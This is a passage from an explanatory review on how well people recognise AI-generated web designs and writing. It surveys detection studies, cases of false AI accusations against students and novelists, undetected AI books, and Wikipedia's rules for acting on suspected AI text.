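On the first of these scales, the published scores average −0.40 for the AI designs and −0.52 for the human ones. On the second, they average −0.46 and −0.62. The students thus found the human designs at least as conventional as the AI ones. Romero and colleagues conclude that AI tools tend to reinforce conventional patterns, but the human designs in their study show the same tendency. Both kinds of design were also among the best and worst rated overall.

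The comparison is limited because one person made all the human designs and the students saw only still images. Human designers can be much less conventional, as *Design Creativity Bench* showed with their varied screens. Someone who treats a conventional page as a sign of AI will probably misjudge everyday business software more often than the work of designers who had time to experiment.

### Code, design and copy

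A web page combines code, visual design and written copy, and each can have a different maker. A designer might draw a page and have AI write the code, or a shop owner might fill a human-made template with AI text. Mixed authorship also complicates judgments about prose, but the parts of a page are easier to separate. A visitor who correctly spots AI in the copy may wrongly conclude that AI designed the page.

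Even research comparisons can mix human and AI work. Leviathan and colleagues paid independent web developers to make pages for comparison with their system's, and encouraged the developers to use AI tools. Experts were responsible for these "human-expert-made" pages, but AI may have produced some of the code or pictures.

Some of the strongest evidence may be in code that visitors rarely look at. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network of more than 200 sites whose operators left their AI prompts exposed in the pages' JavaScript. An exposed prompt is much better evidence than a purple button, because few people would have a reason to put a prompt in a page they wrote themselves. But these prompts were for generating content, so on their own they show where the words came from but not who designed the layout.

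SiteBlob also found that a broader score separated the AI-built sites from the others better than appearance did. The score covered code structure, embedded styling, metadata, accessibility and behaviour on mobile phones. It also included visible cues and patterns in the copy, so the improvement did not come only from hidden code. This result rests on the same ten human-led sites as the comparison of visual features. A tool that leaves traces in the code it generates today may also stop doing so after an update.

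Some older evidence supports looking at code. In the sites that Goree and colleagues followed, appearance became more uniform while the underlying code became more varied. A screenshot therefore cannot show whether two similar-looking pages were built the same way.

Visitors can also test how a page behaves. Imteyaz and colleagues checked whether pages made by five AI design tools followed basic principles of interaction, such as helping people prevent or recover from errors. On the eight tasks that focused on interaction, ChatGPT's pages met six of 16 such requirements, and no other tool's met more than one. Most of the tools did far better on structure and styling. A polished page on which nothing works properly might therefore look like AI output, but the researchers had no human-made pages for comparison, and a person's quick prototype could have the same faults.

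### Why designers expect to recognise AI pages

Default pages probably remain recognisable. The models in *Design Creativity Bench* repeated layouts across different products, and people who build websites say they notice the repetition. Krebs began counting design patterns because many projects on Hacker News had a "generic sterile feeling" that suggested AI. The Fountain Institute's list of tells includes emojis used as icons and cards inside other cards. West guarantees that at least two of any three AI-generated landing pages will have a purple gradient, the font Inter, rounded cards and a grid of three features.

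In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest why so many people leave the default in place. They reviewed 63 papers, blog posts and forum discussions, and built websites with six popular tools. A typical user starts with a short request, such as a playful site for children. The model has to fill in everything the user left out, including the layout, colours and some of the content. The user then sees a finished page and can ask for changes.

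Shin and colleagues argue that the first plausible version of a design tends to limit what users go on to imagine, even though they can steer it in both the first request and later corrections. Beginners may lack the confidence to reject a page that looks professional. Further requests may also break something, or the code may be too complicated for them to edit. In one of their examples, a request for a Japanese retail chain's website led to a sparse page. The models presented this as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design often favours much denser pages.

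Bootstrap and Tailwind had already made websites more alike, but human designers could still make small changes of their own. Shin and colleagues expect vibe coding to reproduce the defaults with fewer such changes. They base this warning largely on what people have written online, and they did not measure how similar finished pages were. If they are right, telltale defaults will be common on beginners' pages and rarer on pages by people who know what to ask for.

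Critics often examine pages they already know to be AI-made, which makes such pages seem easier to recognise than they are. Search Engine Journal's *7 AI Vibe Coding Website Mistakes To Avoid* summarises a podcast in which Aaron Epstein, a partner at the investment firm Y Combinator, and Raphael Schaad, a company founder, reviewed vibe-coded websites. The first problem they raised was letting AI decide the look, which produced generic designs. Their comments are evidence of what such pages have in common, but they were not trying to distinguish the pages from human-made ones.

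### Tests with people

Only one published test seems to have asked people to identify AI-made websites. *Better than human* (Uceda, 2023) reports a survey of 500 business owners by the marketing company Sortlist. The owners judged three sites made with AI tools and two made by agencies or professional designers. Sortlist hid the web addresses and footers, which might have revealed the makers.

| Website | Maker | Share of respondents who judged it AI-made |
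|---|---|---|
| Online shop | AI | 42% |
| Copywriting business | AI | 35% |
| Coffee shop | AI | 57% |
| Translation agency | People | 55% |
| Search and copywriting agency | People | 52% |

The hit rate averaged about 45% and the false alarm rate about 53%, for a likelihood ratio of 0.84. In this test, an "AI" verdict was therefore slight evidence that people had made the site.

The result is weak evidence about websites in general because it depends on five sites. Replacing one or two of them could have reversed it, however many people took part. The survey took place in June 2023, before today's models and their default styles. The report is also inconsistent about which countries the respondents came from. Its description of the method lists France, another passage lists Belgium instead, and the results include figures for India, which is in neither list.

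Some of the respondents' evidence may not have been visual. Juana Corbalán, who runs a web agency and took the test, criticised the online shop for text so generic that it could fit any situation, and for sections arranged like a ready-made template. The first criticism is about the prose, and the second could apply to many human-made sites.

Experts did badly in a related test using an application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program uses another. An API has no colours or layout. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), only three of 16 experts identified an API design as AI-generated. Several of those who thought a human had designed it cited its consistency and thorough treatment of unusual cases, which they attributed to an experienced engineer. The three who were right found it too elegant. Since all 16 judged the same AI design, their mistakes may reflect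 that design more than experts' ability.

In other studies, raters compare human and AI interfaces without being asked who made them. Leviathan and colleagues showed raters pairs of pages made for the same request. The raters preferred the human expert's page in 50.0% of comparisons and the AI system's in 35.3%, and had no preference in the rest. Someone who always guessed that the preferred page was the human expert's would have been right in about 59% of the pairs where the rater had a preference. Perceived quality would have been a weak guide to authorship, even with both pages side by side.

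UNC Hussman's *Unveiling the Invisible Hand* describes an eye-tracking study that compared one human-designed site with one made entirely by AI. The AI site looked fairly attractive but was clumsy to navigate. Because the study tested only one site of each kind, it cannot show whether that difference is typical. *UI-Bench* (2025) reports more than 4,000 expert comparisons between pages made by different AI tools, but the researchers left comparisons with human designs for later work.

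None of these studies tests the people most likely to succeed, designers who work with AI tools every day. They might do as well with web pages as the expert freelancers did with articles. To find out, researchers would have to show them unlabelled pages made by people and by current models, including some for which the user had told the model what style to use.

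## Case reports of false accusations and missed AI content

A wrong guess about authorship can hurt someone, and the person who made it may never find out. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* reports that Jenny Campbell answered a serious question about mental health on Reddit using a formula she had learned, which was to begin with an affirmation, work through the problem and end with another affirmation. Someone soon replied that AI had written her comment. Her profile shows her defending herself against roughly a dozen such accusations over five months, and some of them turned into harassment.

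The commenters seldom gave a reason. Campbell is deaf and relied on writing as a child because she struggled to communicate in other ways. She suspects people are reacting to how well she writes. WHYY does not mention any independent check of who wrote the comments, so calling these false alarms relies on her own account.

### Students who challenged the verdict

Orion Newby's case is better documented. Newby, who has learning and neurological disabilities, was in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York State when he submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme for students with disabilities had worked on it with him. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. According to Newsday, the professor cited a score of 100% from Turnitin's detector and wrote that the essay lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion".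 Two other detectors classified the essay as human-written.

The professor had known Newby for less than a semester, so he or she had little earlier writing to compare the essay with. A tutor's help can also change how an essay sounds.

Adelphi sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop, and a second offence could have led to expulsion. The official who had ruled against him also rejected his appeal. His family sued, spent a six-figure sum on legal costs and won in January 2026. The judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record.

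CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. LCW's legal summary, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), describes a narrower ruling, in which the judge annulled Adelphi's finding because the university had not meaningfully addressed the other detectors' results and had broken its own rules on hearings and appeals. A court can annul a finding on those grounds without establishing who wrote the essay.

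In Russia, the Supreme Court of Tatarstan ruled that a Moscow university had unlawfully expelled a student after software marked her thesis as AI-generated. The teachers' newspaper Учительская газета reports in *Студентка московского вуза, отчисленная из-за ИИ, доказала свою невиновность* (2026) that she proved her supervisor's conclusions wrong. In Texas, Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work.

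Some accusations are correct. In October 2026, the provost of Dartmouth College resigned after a detector flagged his writing. A faculty committee found that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing and had not been forthcoming about it (Williams, 2026, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*). The flag was apparently right, although the committee's wording describes a mixture of human and AI work.

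### Novels whose authorship remains in doubt

In March 2026 Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after people online accused her of using AI, although no one had publicly established who wrote the book. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the AI detector Pangram scored the novel as 78% AI, and Hachette cancelled the American edition and pulped the British one.

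Ballard denied using AI and suggested that someone she had hired to edit the book might have introduced it. If so, the detector could have been right about the text even though Ballard was wrongly accused. Hachette told the *New York Times* that it had reviewed the text at length, but the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus about how the book was written.

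Jerry Falade lost a bigger deal that summer, a two-book offer reported at more than $2 million, according to *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026). His first crime novel had drawn the offer after going to a fourteen-way auction. People who had read the manuscript then began to say that it looked like AI. Within days, Falade's agents withdrew the novel because they could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade denies using AI and complained that nobody had asked him anything.

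Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) concludes that there is no way to know whether AI helped write the book. It advises authors to keep their notes, drafts and edits, but says this may not work.

Sharing drafts and notes did not help an author whose agent dropped her in late 2026, after a British publisher had run her manuscript through the AI detector Pangram. She produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that such documents are weak evidence of who wrote a text, because writers can use AI throughout revision. Drafts are strong evidence only if people who wrote without AI are much more likely to have them than people who used it.

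### Changing style to avoid suspicion

Some writers change their writing to avoid accusations. Campbell stopped using em dashes after reading that they were a hallmark of AI, and began putting mistakes into her comments, which she calls "painful". Erisson, the student who gave up dashes and semicolons, explains for the McGill Office for Science and Society that she also stopped writing consecutive sentences of more than 20 words.

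People who do use AI make similar changes. In TechRadar's *Blade Runners of LinkedIn are hunting for replicants*, a director at a brand agency says she programmed ChatGPT to remove em dashes from anything it helps her edit. The dash is part of the agency's house style, but she feared readers would judge her for using AI.

Campbell's change makes a dash slightly better evidence of AI, while the director's makes it worse evidence.

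Deliberate mistakes may not protect a writer either. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, asked 74 school and university students in Vermont about AI writing. The students disagreed about whether grammatical errors or their absence suggested AI, and about whether AI text was flowery or plain. One student described it as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors. Yet more than 90% of the students felt they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something.

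### Writing that does not suit its setting

Morgenstern and colleagues also collected Wikipedia editors' reasons for marking pages as AI-generated. The editors often complained of enthusiasm and a promotional tone, whereas the students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion. Each group named the opposite of what its setting calls for, since students expect their friends to care about a conversation and Wikipedia articles are supposed to be neutral. The researchers conclude that people often suspect AI because a text doesn't suit its context, whatever its features.

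Both groups could still be right about the texts they see. A chatbot may sound noncommittal when someone asks for an opinion and promotional when someone asks for an article about a company. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether anyone's judgments were correct.

Their explanation fits the accusations against Campbell and Newby. Campbell wrote like a counsellor on a site where most people write casually, and Newsday reported that Adelphi considered Newby's essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. If readers treat this kind of mismatch as a sign of AI, people who write more formally than those around them will be falsely accused more often, even when no detector is used.

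An accusation of AI use may be a way of dismissing someone's opinion rather than a judgment about authorship. When Morgenstern and colleagues showed the students a short conversation in which one person replied "this feels very chatgpt", some took the remark that way.

### AI text that passed as human work

People discovered several cases of missed AI text through clues other than style. In May 2026, readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, found that a chatbot had invented some of its citations and source material. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) describes the backlash. Finding the errors required checking the sources, so a similar book with accurate citations might have attracted no attention.

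Other cases became known because the writer disclosed them. The University of Liverpool's article mentions Coral Hart, a romance author who boasted to the *New York Times* of having used AI to write and self-publish about 200 books under 21 pen names. The University of Melbourne's *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* discusses a case at the newspaper itself.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales records. None of the books with substantial amounts of detected AI text disclosed the use of AI, but they sold on a commercial scale and took top-ranked positions from other books. The detector may have misjudged some books, and good sales don't prove that buyers were fooled, because some may have guessed and not cared.

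### Fraud without spelling mistakes

Unrecognized AI text can do more harm when a criminal uses it. People have long learned to look for spelling and grammar mistakes in fraudulent emails. This still catches careless fraudsters, but chatbots make few such mistakes, so correct prose is no longer much reassurance that an email is genuine. Polished prose may also make readers less likely to suspect AI, as seems to have happened with the German lecturers.

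The fraudulent websites that Axios described had exposed prompts in their code, not on the visible page. Victims of fraud may never learn whether AI wrote the message, so it is hard to document how often they were deceived because the wording was polished. Recognising AI would not reliably identify fraud, since honest companies use it too and people can write convincing scams without it. Readers can instead check whether the sender is genuine through a known phone number or address.

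### Counting accusations

Few surveys measure how often people face false accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers reported this as white and Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and some teenagers who had used AI may have denied it.

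Even if 10% of students truthfully report a false accusation, the false alarm rate for a single essay can be much lower. For example, if teachers check ten essays by each student, none of whom uses AI, and wrongly flag 1% of the essays, about 10% of the students will face at least one false accusation, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Counts of public complaints are even harder to interpret. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education*, a 2025 analysis of social media posts, found 108 posts by students who described false accusations and 33 by students who had cheated with AI and been caught. Students who feel wronged have more reason to post than students who were caught cheating, so the share of these posts that describe false accusations (77%) probably overstates the share of accusations that are false. The analysis also found 118 posts by teachers who believed they had discovered cheating,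 and 46 about cheating that nobody had caught.

Dibia found that 4.4% of 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers alleged that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and no more than 6% in any other category, though the generative AI category had only 37 reviews. Some reviewers cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow writing.

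Dibia's sample consisted of critical reviews that Amazon displayed prominently, so the figures don't show how often readers suspect AI. They also don't show how often the reviewers were right. One book averaged 4.1 stars although half of its critical reviews alleged AI authorship, so other buyers either disagreed or didn't mind.

News coverage is even more selective. Newby's family could afford a lawsuit, and Falade's deal was large enough to attract attention. Neither kind of story would include a student who quietly accepts a zero or a teacher who correctly identifies an AI essay. Calculating a false alarm rate would require knowing how many human-written texts readers had judged, including those they accepted without comment.

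### How Wikipedia acts on suspicion

Wikipedia's volunteers have to judge every day whether text was written by AI, and their rules require stronger evidence for more drastic action. In August 2025 they adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an AI-generated article without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, which summarises a report by 404 Media, lists the kinds of evidence that qualify. These include a leftover chatbot phrase, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and a citation of a paper that doesn't exist or has nothing to do with the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

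Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists many other signs, which editors revise as models change. Neither these signs nor a high score from a detector is enough on its own for speedy deletion. According to the page, false accusations can drive away new editors. It also lists commonly used signs that do not work, including perfect grammar, formal prose, "robotic" prose, and a mixture of casual and formal language. Such a mixture may reflect a writer's youth, technical background or neurodivergence, or the work of several editors.

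Suddenly flawless grammar may indicate that a Wikipedia editor is using AI, especially if the editor wrote differently before ChatGPT's release, while a style that has not changed since before then makes AI less likely. Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every revision, so editors can safely rule out AI for text added before the release. Novelists and students seldom have such a record. The page also recommends asking editors about apparent mistakes, because one who can explain a broken link and supply the right one has probably made an ordinary human error.

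For less certain cases, editors can put a warning banner on a page. Morgenstern and colleagues found 11,882 of these banners placed between October 2024 and September 2026, about 70% of them by three editors. Editors gave a reason for only half of the banners. From July 2026, more than half of the reasons given each month were references to a noticeboard where volunteers coordinate their work on AI text, often with no mention of any feature of the page. The editors may have been relying on a careful investigation or repeating someone else's mistake.

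Once the volunteers have established that an editor has a history of using AI, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also allows them to undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. They may do this only if the editor is blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or if other editors agree that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated.

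This approach draws on evidence from many edits, but it will still remove some human writing, and an inactive editor may not be there to object. Unlike Hachette's pulping of copies of *Shy Girl*, the removal can be reversed, because anyone can restore the text after checking it against its sources and taking responsibility for it.
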